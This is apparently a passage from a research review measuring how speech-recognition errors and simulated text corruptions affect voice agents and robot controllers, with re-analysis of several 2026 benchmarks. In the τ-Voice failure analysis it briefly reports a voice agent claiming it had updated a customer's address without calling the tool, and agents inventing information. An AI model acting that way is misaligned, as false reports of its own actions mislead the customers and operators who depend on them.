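A simple calculation helps to compare these results. Suppose that the recogniser destroys a word that the answer depends on in a share q of the requests, and that the model works out the lost word from context in a share r of those. If the errors fall equally on requests that the model could and couldn't have handled, then

score on transcripts ≈ score on reference text × (1 − q(1 − r))

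In the meetings, q was close to zero because the missing words were mostly fillers. In the Korean test, q was substantial but so was r, because the passage limits what the question can be about. The options in an exam question probably help in the same way. A spoken request to a tool gives the model little context for detecting an error. If somebody asks for a train to one town and the transcript names another, the wrong town is still a valid value, and nothing in the request shows that it is wrong.

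The formula may also explain why language models of very different ability lost a similar proportion of their scores. The factor in brackets depends on the model only through r. If r is low for every model because the word can't be guessed, they all keep about the same share of their scores. In the tool test, the three models kept 75–77%.

Recognition errors also affect details more than the general purpose of a request in recordings of human speakers. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade of Whisper large-v3 and Qwen2.5-7B on the home-assistant recordings from SLURP. Even without added noise, scores were 9 points lower on intents and 24 points lower on details such as names and times with transcripts than with reference text.

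A single misrecognized word can also change the intent. "Is it going to rain on Monday" became "Is it going straight on Monday?", and the cascade classified it as a question about transport. "Heat down" became "Feet down", which the cascade treated as a command to switch off the feet. Very short commands are more vulnerable to such errors than long sentences with the same WER because they contain few other words that could correct the mistake. A controlled experiment by Wang, Su and Xiong also showed that the harm depends on which word changes, as changing a negation did about nine times as much harm as changing a function word.

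### Failures with other causes

Models also do worse on speech than on text for reasons other than misheard words. Laskar and colleagues looked for these other failures in three speech-native models. Across six synthetic voices, they collected the cases in which a model made exactly the right call from a written Confetti request but not from the spoken version, and sorted them by what went wrong.

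| Model | Cases | Wrong value | Wrong decision on whether to call a tool | Wrong tool | Missing or invalid parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 229 | 57% | 26% | 12% | 5% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 254 | 54% | 37% | 6% | 3% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 329 | 40% | 30% | 16% | 15% |

One would expect mishearing to produce wrong values. The other failures, between 43% and 60% of the cases, are harder to explain that way, since a WER of 13.7% barely affected the choice of tool in the test by Peng and colleagues. Laskar and colleagues conclude that better speech recognition alone may not close the gap.

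Some of these failures may be due to chance rather than the audio. Each model answered 313 requests in six voices, so Gemini's 229 cases are 12% of its 1,878 answers. But its average score fell by only 2.6 points, so even allowing for partial credit, it must have done better on many spoken requests than on the written versions. Gains and losses also cancel out in the scores of Kubis and colleagues, and here the models' own randomness probably caused many of the changes in both directions.

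Vague wording lowered scores far more than synthetic speech did. The same team had GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro rewrite the Confetti requests less precisely and gave them to the models in writing. Qwen3-Omni's score fell 24.6 points, from 62.2 to 37.6, compared with a drop of 1.8 points when the original requests were spoken aloud. People may well be less precise when they speak than when they type. Better speech recognition would not fix failures on such requests, and a test that reads written requests aloud will miss them.

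Other failures come from the rules of the test. Peng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks to change the destination of a train booking without giving the order number. OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio asked for the number. The correct response in the test was a function call with that value left blank, so asking counted as a failure, though many users would have preferred to be asked.

### Cascades and speech-native models

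If information is lost in transcription, a model that processes the audio directly should do better. The evidence is mixed, partly because it is hard to find two systems that differ only in whether they use a transcript.

Laskar and colleagues came close by using the same model in three ways: with written requests, with audio, and with text from GPT-4o-Transcribe. These are the Confetti scores:

| Model | Written request | Audio | Transcript |
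|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 73.0 | 70.4 | 71.3 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 64.0 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 62.2 | 60.4 | 58.9 |

Scores on audio and transcripts differed by at most 1.5 points, with audio higher in some cases and transcripts in others. The choice of language model made a much larger difference. On the written requests, Qwen3 models ranged from 26.6 for the smallest to 70.7 for the 32B version, which scored well above Qwen3-Omni. A developer who builds a cascade can pick any text model, and this choice may raise scores by more than transcription lowers them.

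That comparison used fairly clear speech, whereas Choi and colleagues added babble, a mixture of three to seven other voices, to human recordings. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech-native model, and Qwen2.5, a text model of the same size, on the same written examples, and used Whisper large-v3 to transcribe the audio for the text model. The table shows the results for the 7B versions on the SLURP requests and on the team's own recordings of smart-home commands, which the models have to turn into tool calls.

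| Test | System | Written | Clean speech | 5 dB | 0 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent (SLURP) | Speech-native | 91.6 | 86.0 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| | Cascade | 91.2 | 82.0 | 50.7 | 26.1 |
| Details, F1 (SLURP) | Speech-native | 83.2 | 65.1 | 42.3 | 22.4 |
| | Cascade | 83.9 | 59.8 | 39.6 | 20.7 |
| Whole tool call | Speech-native | 94.4 | 90.2 | 76.8 | 55.3 |
| | Cascade | 93.9 | 89.7 | 73.6 | 44.8 |

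The two systems are almost equal on written requests, so their difference on speech comes from how they handle the audio. The speech-native model was ahead in every condition, and its lead on tool calls grew from half a point in clean speech to over 10 points in the loudest babble. It could often recover a request such as "Turn off the screen brightness", which Whisper transcribed as "turn off this room privately". The audio still supports other readings, which are lost when the recogniser outputs only its best guess.

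The advantage was less consistent for exact details. With the smaller 3B models, the cascade was slightly better on SLURP details at 5 dB and below, and better on tool calls in clean speech and light noise. In one example, Whisper correctly transcribed a request for rap music, and the cascade passed on "rap". The speech-native model recognised a request for music but chose rock. Choi and colleagues tested only one family of models and trained each once, so small differences in the table may not hold elsewhere.

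Jung and Choi's Korean comparison shows how easily a difference between language models can be mistaken for a difference in speech recognition. The speech-native Qwen2.5-Omni beat a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B by 3.7 F1 points without noise and 11.2 points at −10 dB. But it scored 85.0 on spoken questions, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.9 on the written ones. Even perfect transcription would only give Qwen2.5-7B the written questions, so Qwen2.5-Omni must also be better at the task itself, perhaps because of its further training. Only the growth of its lead, about 7.5 points, is good evidence that it copes better with noise.

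Two commercial speech-native models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-Audio, scored highest among the untrained systems in the tool test by Peng and colleagues (69.0 and 68.3, against 49.0 for Whisper with Qwen3-32B). Without their scores on written requests, we can't tell how much of that lead comes from better speech recognition.

### Whole telephone calls

Tests of single requests may overstate the damage from recognition errors, because in a call the customer can correct a misunderstanding and the agent can ask again. But a call also offers more opportunities for error. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested speech-native agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI on 278 customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telephone company, all taken from a text benchmark. A language model plays the customer and a synthetic voice speaks its lines, while the agent looks up orders and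 changes records in a database. The agent passes if the database ends in the right state and the customer has been given the required information.

In the clean condition, the customer has an American accent, waits their turn and speaks without background noise, though the audio is telephone quality. In the realistic condition, customers have various accents, the audio has noise and short dropouts, and customers interrupt, cough or talk to someone else in the room.

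| System | Clean | Realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Google, gemini-live-2.5-flash | 31% | 26% |
| OpenAI, gpt-realtime-1.5 | 49% | 35% |
| xAI, grok-voice-agent | 51% | 38% |

GPT-5 completed 85% of the same tasks in text. Ray and colleagues emphasise this comparison and conclude that voice agents keep only 30–45% of the ability of text agents under realistic conditions. But GPT-5 is a different model from those behind the voice agents, and it can reason at length before it answers, which would leave a caller waiting in silence. GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason first, completed 54%, only 3 points more than the best voice agent in clean audio. On the telephone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 completed 34% and xAI's voice agent 58%. Most of the gap between the voice agents and GPT-5 existed in clean audio, so background noise and accents can't explain it.

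To separate the causes, the researchers added one difficulty at a time to the shop's 114 tasks.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 45% | 71% | 48% | 55% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% | 51% |
| With accents | 44% | 60% | 30% | 44% |
| With interruptions and asides | 33% | 57% | 52% | 47% |
| All together | 30% | 45% | 39% | 38% |

Accents caused the largest average loss, but almost all of it came from OpenAI's and xAI's agents. The accents are synthetic, so Ray and colleagues treat these results as indicative only. xAI's agent did better with all the difficulties combined than with accents alone, which suggests that chance shifts these figures by several points.

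Interruptions and asides lowered scores by 7 points on average, more than noise did, and handling them has little to do with recognising words. OpenAI's agent reacted to nearly every cough, "mm-hmm" and remark to somebody else. xAI's agent often started talking before the customer had finished, and Google's failed to respond to about a third of the customer's turns.

#### What went wrong in the failed calls

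The most direct evidence on recognition errors comes from 91 failed calls that two people examined independently. For each call, they recorded the first serious error and whether the agent or the simulated customer had made it. They initially agreed on 84% of the calls and settled the rest by discussion.

The calls cover two groups of tasks. The first group is tasks that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 both completed in text but most voice agents failed even in clean audio, and the second is tasks that most voice agents completed in clean audio but not under realistic conditions.

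| First serious error | Failed in clean audio | Failed only in realistic audio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: mistake in reasoning or in following the rules | 13 | 16 |
| Agent: misheard the customer | 10 | 16 |
| Agent: invented something | 6 | 6 |
| Agent: no response, or detected speech wrongly | 1 | 4 |
| Agent: ran out of time | 4 | 1 |
| Simulated customer | 9 | 5 |
| Total | 43 | 48 |

The agent misheard the customer in 23% of the calls in the first group and 33% of those in the second. More calls failed for other reasons. Agents lost track of requests with several parts, and one told the customer it had updated an address when it had not called the tool that does so. About 15% of the failures were caused by the simulated customer, so part of the gap between text and voice comes from the test itself.

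Mishearing does particular damage when a voice agent is identifying the customer. The agent has to find the customer's account, usually by name or e-mail address, before it may change anything. Ray and colleagues had instructed the agents to ask customers to spell these out, but the agents still got them wrong. One wrong letter at this stage can make the whole task fail, though the same error would do no harm in a remark about the weather. These agents made errors in names even though they take in audio directly, without a transcript.

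In a summary for the ICML machine-learning conference, *τ-Voice* attributes the gap largely to voice itself. Its error count supports this only if "voice" includes everything that changes when an agent has to talk in real time, such as having less time to think. Misheard words account for about three in ten of the failures it examined.

Later results support this. Sierra, the company that built the benchmark, reports in its post *𝜏-voice* a best score of 67%, from an April 2026 xAI model that reasons before it answers. The best score on the same tasks about two months earlier was 29 points lower. The new model may also recognize speech better, but Sierra attributes the jump to reasoning. When the post appeared, Sierra had not yet published results for cascades, which it calls the cleanest way to separate the effect of voice from that of the model's design.

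## What do recognition-error tests show about robots that follow instructions?

Unlike a telephone agent, a robot has a camera that shows which objects the speaker could mean. The camera can help the robot repair a faulty transcript, but it can also let the robot finish a task without using the transcript at all, which makes many of the results below hard to interpret.

### Spoken household instructions

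In *Multimodal Speech Recognition for Language-Guided Embodied Agents*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) studied how to repair transcripts. They used ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated household agent receives a written goal, such as "Find an egg in the fridge and microwave it", and a list of written steps. A text-to-speech program read the steps aloud. To imitate noisy conditions, the researchers replaced some of the spoken words with random noise. Some versions masked 20%, 40% or all of the common nouns in each step, and others masked 20% or 40% of all the words.

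They trained two recognisers on this damaged speech. The two were almost identical, except that one also received an image of what the agent saw at that moment. If noise covers the last word of "Put the egg in the microwave", a recogniser with only audio may guess "fridge", while the image shows a microwave. These are the results for rooms that also occurred in the training data:

| Masked words | WER, audio only | WER, audio and image | Masked words recovered, audio only | Masked words recovered, audio and image |
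|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6% | 11.9% | – | – |
| 20% of common nouns | 20.0% | 19.9% | 61.1% | 64.3% |
| 40% of common nouns | 26.4% | 24.5% | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| All common nouns | 34.0% | 30.4% | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| 20% of all words | 35.2% | 29.3% | 51.4% | 57.7% |
| 40% of all words | 49.9% | 46.4% | 38.8% | 45.9% |

Household instructions are so predictable that, even without the image, the recogniser got 48% of the nouns right when noise had replaced every common one. The wrong guesses are more worrying, because they are probably often words like "fridge", which keep the instruction fluent but send the agent to the wrong place. The image helped less in unfamiliar rooms, where it raised noun recovery from 48.4% to 52.0%.

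Chang and colleagues then passed the transcripts to Episodic Transformer, an agent trained on written instructions. It completed fewer tasks with transcripts than with the reference text, even when no words were masked. Transcripts made with the image reduced task completion less than those made without it, and this advantage grew as the researchers masked more nouns.

The size of the loss is a poor guide to how much recognition errors would harm a household robot's performance. The agent received the goal as error-free text, so it could often find a lost noun there. The example goal, for instance, names both the fridge and the microwave. A person speaking to a robot would speak the goal too. On the other hand, the part of the recogniser that writes the words had learned only from ALFRED's instructions, and the recogniser's error rate was 12.6% on a clear synthetic voice, higher than a good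 current recogniser's would be. Chang and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and want it repeated with human speakers and more realistic noise. Still, their test had an agent act on a recogniser's output, which the 2026 tests below don't do.

### What the 2026 benchmarks call recognition errors

Most recent tests evaluate vision-language-action models (VLAs), robot controllers that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The tests usually run in LIBERO, a simulated tabletop environment whose four main suites have ten tasks each. Spatial varies where a bowl stands, Object varies which item the robot should fetch, Goal varies what the robot should do in one fixed scene, and Long has tasks with several steps. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* that developers train each released model on one fixed instruction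 per task and test it on the same instructions. An ordinary LIBERO score therefore doesn't show whether a model can handle any other wording.

#### Gibberish and look-alike letters

Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *STRONG-VLA*, built a set of 28 perturbations, 12 of them to the instruction. The main text describes one family, "linguistic corruption", as noise from sources such as speech-recognition errors and faulty transmission. The appendix attributes it to encoding problems, typing errors and transmission faults, and doesn't mention speech. The family's four operators add random characters before the instruction, add random characters after it, replace letters with accented lookalikes, and insert stray symbols and spaces.

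The table shows the share of LIBERO tasks that three models completed before Xie and colleagues trained them further. OpenVLA is an open model with seven billion parameters, OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of it, and π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence. The last row belongs to a different family in the paper, "semantics drift".

| Change to the instruction | Example | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
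|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.3% | 96.5% | 89.8% |
| Random characters after | "basket NbrnTP 3fAbnFbmO HnKYa XRvj7" | 25.8% | 93.0% | 39.0% |
| Random characters before | "NbrnTP 3fAbnFbmO HnKYa XRvj7 pick up" | 54.0% | 95.5% | 54.5% |
| Look-alike letters | "å" for "a" | 44.3% | 91.0% | 86.8% |
| Stray symbols and spaces | "pi ck up ???the crea???mcheese" | 57.5% | 86.3% | 54.0% |
| Different preposition | "into the basket" for "in the basket" | 64.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |

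A speech recogniser would make very few of these errors. When it writes something nobody said, it usually writes words or a stock phrase, not strings that mix capitals and digits. If it mistook English for Swedish, it might write "å", but it would change whole words rather than single letters. The split in "pi ck" resembles a real error, such as "to day" for "today", but question marks in the middle of a word do not.

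The operators also tend to leave more of the instruction intact than recognition errors do. The instruction "pick up the cream cheese and place it in the basket" has 11 words, so adding four random strings gives it a word error rate of 36%, even though every original word remains. This tests whether a model can ignore added text. A speech recogniser more often drops or replaces words the robot needs.

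Of the changes tested, a speech recogniser is most likely to replace "in" with "into". This change lowered OpenVLA's score by about six points and OpenVLA-OFT's by three, while π0 scored slightly higher with it.

Another family of tests, "contextual distractors", puts fluent but irrelevant text before the instruction. A microphone that picks up a conversation in the same room could cause something similar. With a few sentences about unrelated objects, OpenVLA-OFT completed 2.3% of the tasks, π0 3.0% and OpenVLA 17.5%. The length of the text can't be the whole explanation, since OpenVLA-OFT scored 95% when the instruction appeared twice. A developer who took the "linguistic corruption" scores as a test of speech input would conclude that OpenVLA-OFT was nearly immune to noisy text, even though unrelated English sentences made it fail almost every task.

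The simulated scores also failed to predict results on a real arm. Xie and colleagues had OpenVLA-OFT put a cube on a plate and a carrot in a bowl, ten times each. It succeeded 18 times out of 20 with the normal instruction, but only once with random characters added at the end. The same operator had lowered its score by only 3.5 points in simulation. Twenty attempts is a small sample, but a fall from 18 to 1 is too large to be chance. Xie and colleagues don't explain the difference.

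#### Random letters

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven vision-language-action models with 22 perturbations of the camera images, the instruction, the robot's sense of its own position, its movements and its surroundings. They ran each model 200 times at each of three strengths of every perturbation. The paper lists one of the 22 as "typo / ASR-like corruption".

According to the appendix, the program deletes, inserts or substitutes characters at random, with a probability of 3%, 10% or 24% per character. It uses no recordings, confusion table or information about pronunciation. If each letter changes independently, about 10%, 29% and 59% of the words in "Put the bowl on the plate", one of the tasks, should contain errors at the three strengths. The two lower rates are plausible for speech in a quiet and a noisy room, but the errors themselves are not, because most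 will be non-words such as "bpwl". Even a recogniser that spells its output letter by letter tends to misspell words as they sound.

The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models completed. The lighting column comes from a different perturbation, the mildest change in scene brightness.

| Model | No perturbation | Slightly different lighting | Letters, 3% | Letters, 10% | Letters, 24% |
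|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.0% | 71.5% | 64.5% | 57.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 68.5% | 66.5% | 61.0% | 58.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 95.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 56.0% | 42.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 24.5% |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 56.0% | 52.5% | 37.5% | 32.5% |

The other two models, AVA-VLA and CogACT, completed 59.5% and 56.5% of the tasks at the middle strength, compared with 95% and 94% without perturbation.

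LIBERO-MOR also tests irrelevant text, and its mildest setting adds one unrelated clause to the full instruction. This reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% and AVA-VLA to 1.5%, while the other five models kept 60–73% of their normal scores. For OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA, the perturbation with "ASR" in its label did much less harm than the added clause, which resembles overheard speech.

### A loss that looks like the test set-up

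Chen and colleagues summarise each result as retention, the success rate with the perturbation divided by the success rate without it:

retention = SR_perturbed / SR_clean

With 3% of the letters in its instructions changed, π0.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 71.5%, or 74% of its original level. Taken at face value, the changed letters made the robot fail at about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise do.

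That is hard to believe, because the losses are so similar across unrelated and almost invisible changes. Saving the camera image as a JPEG file at quality 90, which most people would not notice, lowered the scores of six models by between 22.5 and 34 points. π0.5 scored between 68.5% and 76% on 18 of the 22 perturbations at their mildest. These include a slight change in lighting, faint image noise, a few synonyms in the instruction and small errors in the measured joint angles. Apart from extra objects in the scene, no perturbation at any strength left any of the five models in the table with a retention above 79%.

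The results with extra objects also point to the set-up. π0.5 completed 75.5% of the tasks with one added object, 82% with three, and 93% with five. If the objects were distracting the robot, its completion rate should have fallen as more were added. Chen and colleagues attribute small reversals of this kind to chance and to peculiarities of individual tasks, but a rise of 17.5 points, with 200 runs per setting, is too large to be chance.

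One possible cause is the time limit. LIBERO normally has a different limit for each suite, as Watts and Cui (2026) describe in *Rephrase Before You Act*, whereas LIBERO-MOR has a single limit of 220 steps. The Long suite, whose tasks take the most steps, makes up a quarter of the test. Suppose the perturbed runs on these tasks ran out of time and the clean runs did not. Then even a harmless perturbation would lower the score to about three quarters of its normal value. This fits the figures surprisingly well:

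| Model | Three quarters of the clean score | Best score under any perturbation except extra objects |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.4% | 70.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 71.3% | 68.5% |
| TBD-VLA | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| UniVLA | 59.3% | 57.0% |

This is a conjecture. Chen and colleagues describe the same protocol for clean and perturbed runs, so the difference would have to come from a mistake in carrying it out. They do disclose that some perturbed runs of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT came from an older version of the benchmark's list of runs. The conjecture also doesn't explain the scores with five extra objects, unless those runs had a longer limit. Separate success rates for each suite would settle the question.

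A safer way to measure the effect of misspellings is to compare them with a nearly harmless change from the same test, slightly different lighting. With 3% of the letters changed, scores were 0.5 to 3.5 points lower than under the different lighting, which could be chance over 200 runs. With 24% changed, they were lower by 10.5 points for OpenVLA-OFT, 16.5 for π0.5 and 38 for TBD-VLA. So random misspellings do harm these models, but the mildest level does little or nothing, and retention exaggerates the harm at every level.

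### Robots that do not need the instruction

A model can also appear robust to errors in the instruction because it makes little use of the instruction. Parekh, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) noticed this before the current generation of VLAs, in *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation*. They used a benchmark whose instructions mix words with pictures of objects, such as "Put the [picture] on the [picture]", and replaced the words, but not the pictures, with meaningless strings of letters. They expected success to fall to about the level of chance, but on the easiest tasks the best model fell from 82.7% to 50.8%, still well above chance. The two pictured objects and the table apparently provided much of the information needed for the task.

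#### Giving the robot the wrong instruction

Meaningless text has a drawback as a test. If a model fails on it, the reason may be that the text is unlike anything in its training data, and not that it needed the information. Li and colleagues therefore gave each model the instruction for a different task from the same suite, which is fluent and familiar, and left the scene and the test for success unchanged. From the results they calculated the share of success that depends on the instruction:

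language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

For OpenVLA-OFT, this share is 100% on Goal, where ten different tasks start from the same scene, but 2% on Object. When the instruction named the wrong grocery item, OpenVLA-OFT still put the right one in the basket 96% of the time, because each scene in Object always has the same target. On Spatial, it could pick the right bowl 74% of the time without the correct instruction. For the older OpenVLA, the share is at least 97% on every suite.

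The share of a model's success that depends on the instruction limits how much a garbled instruction can lower its score, as long as the garbled text is no worse for the model than a wrong instruction. If a model needs the instruction for 2% of its success, even the worst possible mishearing of the object's name can lower its score by only about two points. Li and colleagues found this pattern with reworded instructions, which lowered OpenVLA's scores by 15.6 to 38 points, depending on the suite, but reliably lowered those of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only on the Goal suite, by 10.4 and 7.2 points.

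This explains only part of the large gap between OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT in STRONG-VLA. OpenVLA-OFT scored 93% with random characters at the end of the instruction. If the four suites count equally, it must have scored at least 72% on Goal, even if it made no mistakes on the other three. It can't succeed on Goal without using the instruction, so it did pick out the request despite the added characters there. The average over all four suites doesn't show how much of the score comes from tasks that require the instruction.

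Li and colleagues also had a language model write instructions with typing errors and irregular capital letters. These lowered OpenVLA's success on Spatial by 28.8 points, less than changing the sentence structure (48.0) but more than replacing words with synonyms (14.8). They are closer to what a person might type than random letter changes are, but they are unlike recognition errors because a second language model had to confirm that each altered instruction still meant the same thing. This check filters out cases where a recogniser turns one object into another. It was also unreliable. One of the researchers reread 240 altered instructions of all kinds and judged that 78 had changed the task, though leaving these out did not noticeably change the measured drops in success.

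#### Random nouns and unrelated sentences

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a test that resembles an extreme recognition failure. In one version, they replaced every object name in the instruction with a random noun and kept the rest of the sentence. In another, they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence. The table shows results for two of their four models on two suites, where success means completing the original task.

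| Instruction | π0.5, Object | π0.5, Goal | GR00T N1.7, Object | GR00T N1.7, Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.2% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 97.5% |
| Random nouns | 96.6% | 81.5% | 94.4% | 75.2% |
| Unrelated sentence | 64.9% | 11.7% | 52.8% | 4.0% |

π0.5 still completed 96.6% of the Object tasks when every object name was wrong. It did what it always does in that scene, rather than working out the correct names from the transcript. Even on Goal it completed 81.5%, perhaps because the verbs and prepositions narrow down which task is meant. For example, only one task in that suite begins with "turn on".

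Jiang and colleagues also asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. On the Object suite, π0.5 went for the old target in 86.5% of the runs and for the requested one in 13.0%. GR00T N1.7 went for the old target in 96.5% and for the requested one in 1.3%. The result was similar on real robots in six scenes, where π0.5 went for the old target 80.8% of the time and GR00T N1.7 did so 94.2% of the time. In simulation, two models of another type, which learn to predict future camera images as well as movements, also tended to go for the old target.

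These models would pass a test with misheard object names and then fetch the wrong thing when the recogniser made no mistake. Jiang and colleagues could work out from a model's internal states which object the instruction named, with high accuracy, but the name had little influence on where the arm went.

Estimates of how much a model relies on its instructions also depend on the test. Li and colleagues found that a wrong instruction cut π0.5's success on Object by 67%, so it completed only about a third of the tasks. In Jiang and colleagues' test, π0.5 still completed the original task 69.5% of the time when asked for a different object. The two teams chose the wrong instructions differently and may have used different versions of the model.

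### One plausible word

Changing one ordinary word in an instruction can do more harm than garbling the text, which is easier to notice. Watts and Cui had a language model propose pairs of instructions that differ by one edit and mean the same thing, and ran each instruction many times in simulation. π0.5 turned on a stove in all of its runs when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but in only 2% of them when it was "switch on the hot plate". Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's success rate by 56 percentage points and π0's by 19. In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5's success rate fell by 39.5 points with 24% of the letters changed, and that figure probably includes a large loss from the test set-up.

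The comparison is lopsided because Watts and Cui searched for the most extreme pairs, while LIBERO-MOR averages over 40 tasks. They also didn't correct their significance tests for the number of pairs, and they expect about 21 of the 426 pairs for π0.5 to appear significant by chance. This matters for the smaller differences, but hardly for one between 100% and 2% over 50 runs each. Chance also can't explain why 44% of the pairs differed significantly among tasks that π0.5 had trained on, compared with 5% among other tasks. Watts and Cui think that training on a few fixed phrases makes a model depend on them.

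No recogniser will turn "stove" into "hot plate", since the two sound nothing alike. This pair shows what happens when a user chooses another word, and a test with simulated recognition errors would miss it. But some of the other edits that Watts and Cui describe are the kind of change a recogniser makes all the time:

- **A dropped adjective.** π0 completed a task 69% of the time with the instruction "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% of the time without "purple". In another task, the same adjective lowered success by 30 points, so there a recogniser that lost the word would have helped.
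- **A capital letter.** Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success by 44 points. Many current recognisers write brand names with a capital. A transcript can therefore be perfect by the usual word error rate, which ignores capitals, and still lead to a much lower success rate.
- **A different preposition.** The rules that Watts and Cui derived for rewording instructions include replacing "onto" with "on" and "into" with "in". A recogniser can easily confuse these pairs in fast speech.

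Object names seem to matter most for the stronger models. Li and colleagues' rewordings keep every object name, and they lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score on Goal by 10.4 points. LIBERO-Para, an earlier test built on the same suite, also changes the names, and it lowered the model's score by about 33 points. According to Li and colleagues, the LIBERO-Para paper attributes most of the losses on its test to the changed names. Some names in LIBERO are unusual enough to be difficult for a speech recogniser, which could easily transcribe "moka pot" as "mocha pot". Random letter changes would produce that error only by accident, and adding gibberish to the end of the sentence never would.

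## Does training on simulated errors help with real ones?

Xie and colleagues used their corrupted instructions to train robot controllers as well as to test them. Training also offers an indirect check on realism. If a model trained on simulated errors does better on transcripts of real speech than one trained only on correct text, the simulator may have captured something about real errors. This inference is weaker than it looks, because almost any kind of noise can improve a model, and training cannot recover a word missing from the transcript.

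### Gains on transcripts of human speech

Wang and colleagues at Amazon tested their confusion table on the restaurant dialogues, in which people spoke to an automated booking system. The models had to sort each request into one or more of 25 types. All trained on written requests, and most also trained on copies with errors. The results table shows accuracy for a model based on BERT and for a much smaller network.

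| Added to the written requests | BERT, transcripts | BERT, reference text | Small network, transcripts | Small network, reference text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 97.0 | 76.9 | 87.7 |
| Random words as errors | 80.8 | 96.4 | 77.0 | 87.1 |
| Confusion table, one error rate | 81.0 | 97.0 | 79.7 | 91.8 |
| Confusion table, three error rates | 81.1 | 97.2 | 80.8 | 94.3 |
| Real transcripts | 83.0 | 96.9 | 79.4 | 89.7 |

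BERT gained only 0.3 points from training on simulated errors, compared with 2.3 from training on real transcripts, apparently because the confusion table came from other conversations, which shared less than half of the vocabulary. When Wang and colleagues built the table from the restaurant transcripts, BERT reached 82.9%, almost as good as training on real transcripts. This is fairly strong evidence that realistic errors help.

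The small network gained much more. Its accuracy rose by 3.9 points on transcripts and by 6.5 on reference text, which contains no errors, so learning to tolerate errors can't explain the larger gain there. The three corrupted copies quadrupled the number of training examples, and a small network with few examples probably benefits from any sensible variation. BERT showed a similar pattern when it had only 1% of the training requests, gaining 21 points on transcripts and 20 on reference text.

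Over 90% of the models' mistakes on transcripts were the same whether or not the models had trained on errors. In about a third of these, the transcript had changed the meaning, as when "no Italian food" became "would like Italian food". Most of the rest were requests that had been transcribed entirely wrong. Even a perfect simulator could produce almost no gain on such data.

*An Approach to Improve Robustness of NLP Systems against ASR Errors* compares several error simulators. Cui and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise what users want, then tested it on transcripts of human speech. One set of transcripts came from spoken commands and two came from the restaurant dialogues, one of them produced with a less accurate recogniser setting.

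| Test (accuracy) | Written text only | With random edits | With confusion table | With trained GPT-2 generator | With real transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 93.8 | 94.8 | 94.6 | 97.0 | 98.5 |
| Restaurant, better transcripts | 84.2 | 84.5 | 82.5 | 85.2 | 86.5 |
| Restaurant, worse transcripts | 81.2 | 81.6 | 80.1 | 82.3 | 83.7 |

The generator's gain over random edits is better evidence of realism than its total gain. It closed about 60% of the gap between random edits and real transcripts on the commands, and about a third on the restaurant dialogues, which a different recogniser had transcribed. The confusion table did worse than random edits on all three tests, and on the restaurant dialogues it did worse than training without errors. Wang and colleagues found a small gain on the same dialogues with their own version, so the details of a confusion table evidently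 matter a good deal.

The generator's lead was larger in translation. Cui and colleagues measured it with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's word sequences match those of a human translator. On MSLT, a collection of recorded conversations, English-to-German translation scored 26.2 from human transcripts and 13.9 from the recogniser's. Training on the generator's errors raised the score from the recogniser's transcripts to 20.2. Training on errors from the confusion table gave 14.3, and training on text with words replaced by sound-alikes gave 13.7.

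Part of that lead may come from punctuation. Their recogniser turned "Classic" into "class. Sick", and a wrong sentence break like this can ruin a translation. The generator learned from whole transcripts and could imitate such breaks, while a simulator that swaps words probably could not.

#### Practising repair as well

The letter-rewriting simulator of Tam and colleagues seems to have produced the largest gain. They tested it on transcripts, with a WER of 24%, of people's spoken questions about hotels, restaurants and attractions. A BERT model had to match each question to one of 95 topics, such as whether the wifi is free. It chose correctly 79.2% of the time when trained on written dialogues, 83.8% when simulated errors were added to the training text, and 93.3% when it was also trained to restore the original words. So about two thirds of the gain came from adding the restoration task.

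The test was small. It used half of 263 dialogues, and the percentages fit a total of about 105 questions, so the gain is roughly 15 questions. Tam and colleagues highlight a score of 93.3%, but another setting of the repair task, which tied with that one on the tuning data, scored 89.5% on the test. In the official evaluation, with 1,988 dialogues, their system picked the right document 71% of the time, against 50% for the organisers' baseline. But their system differs from the baseline in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on simulated errors.

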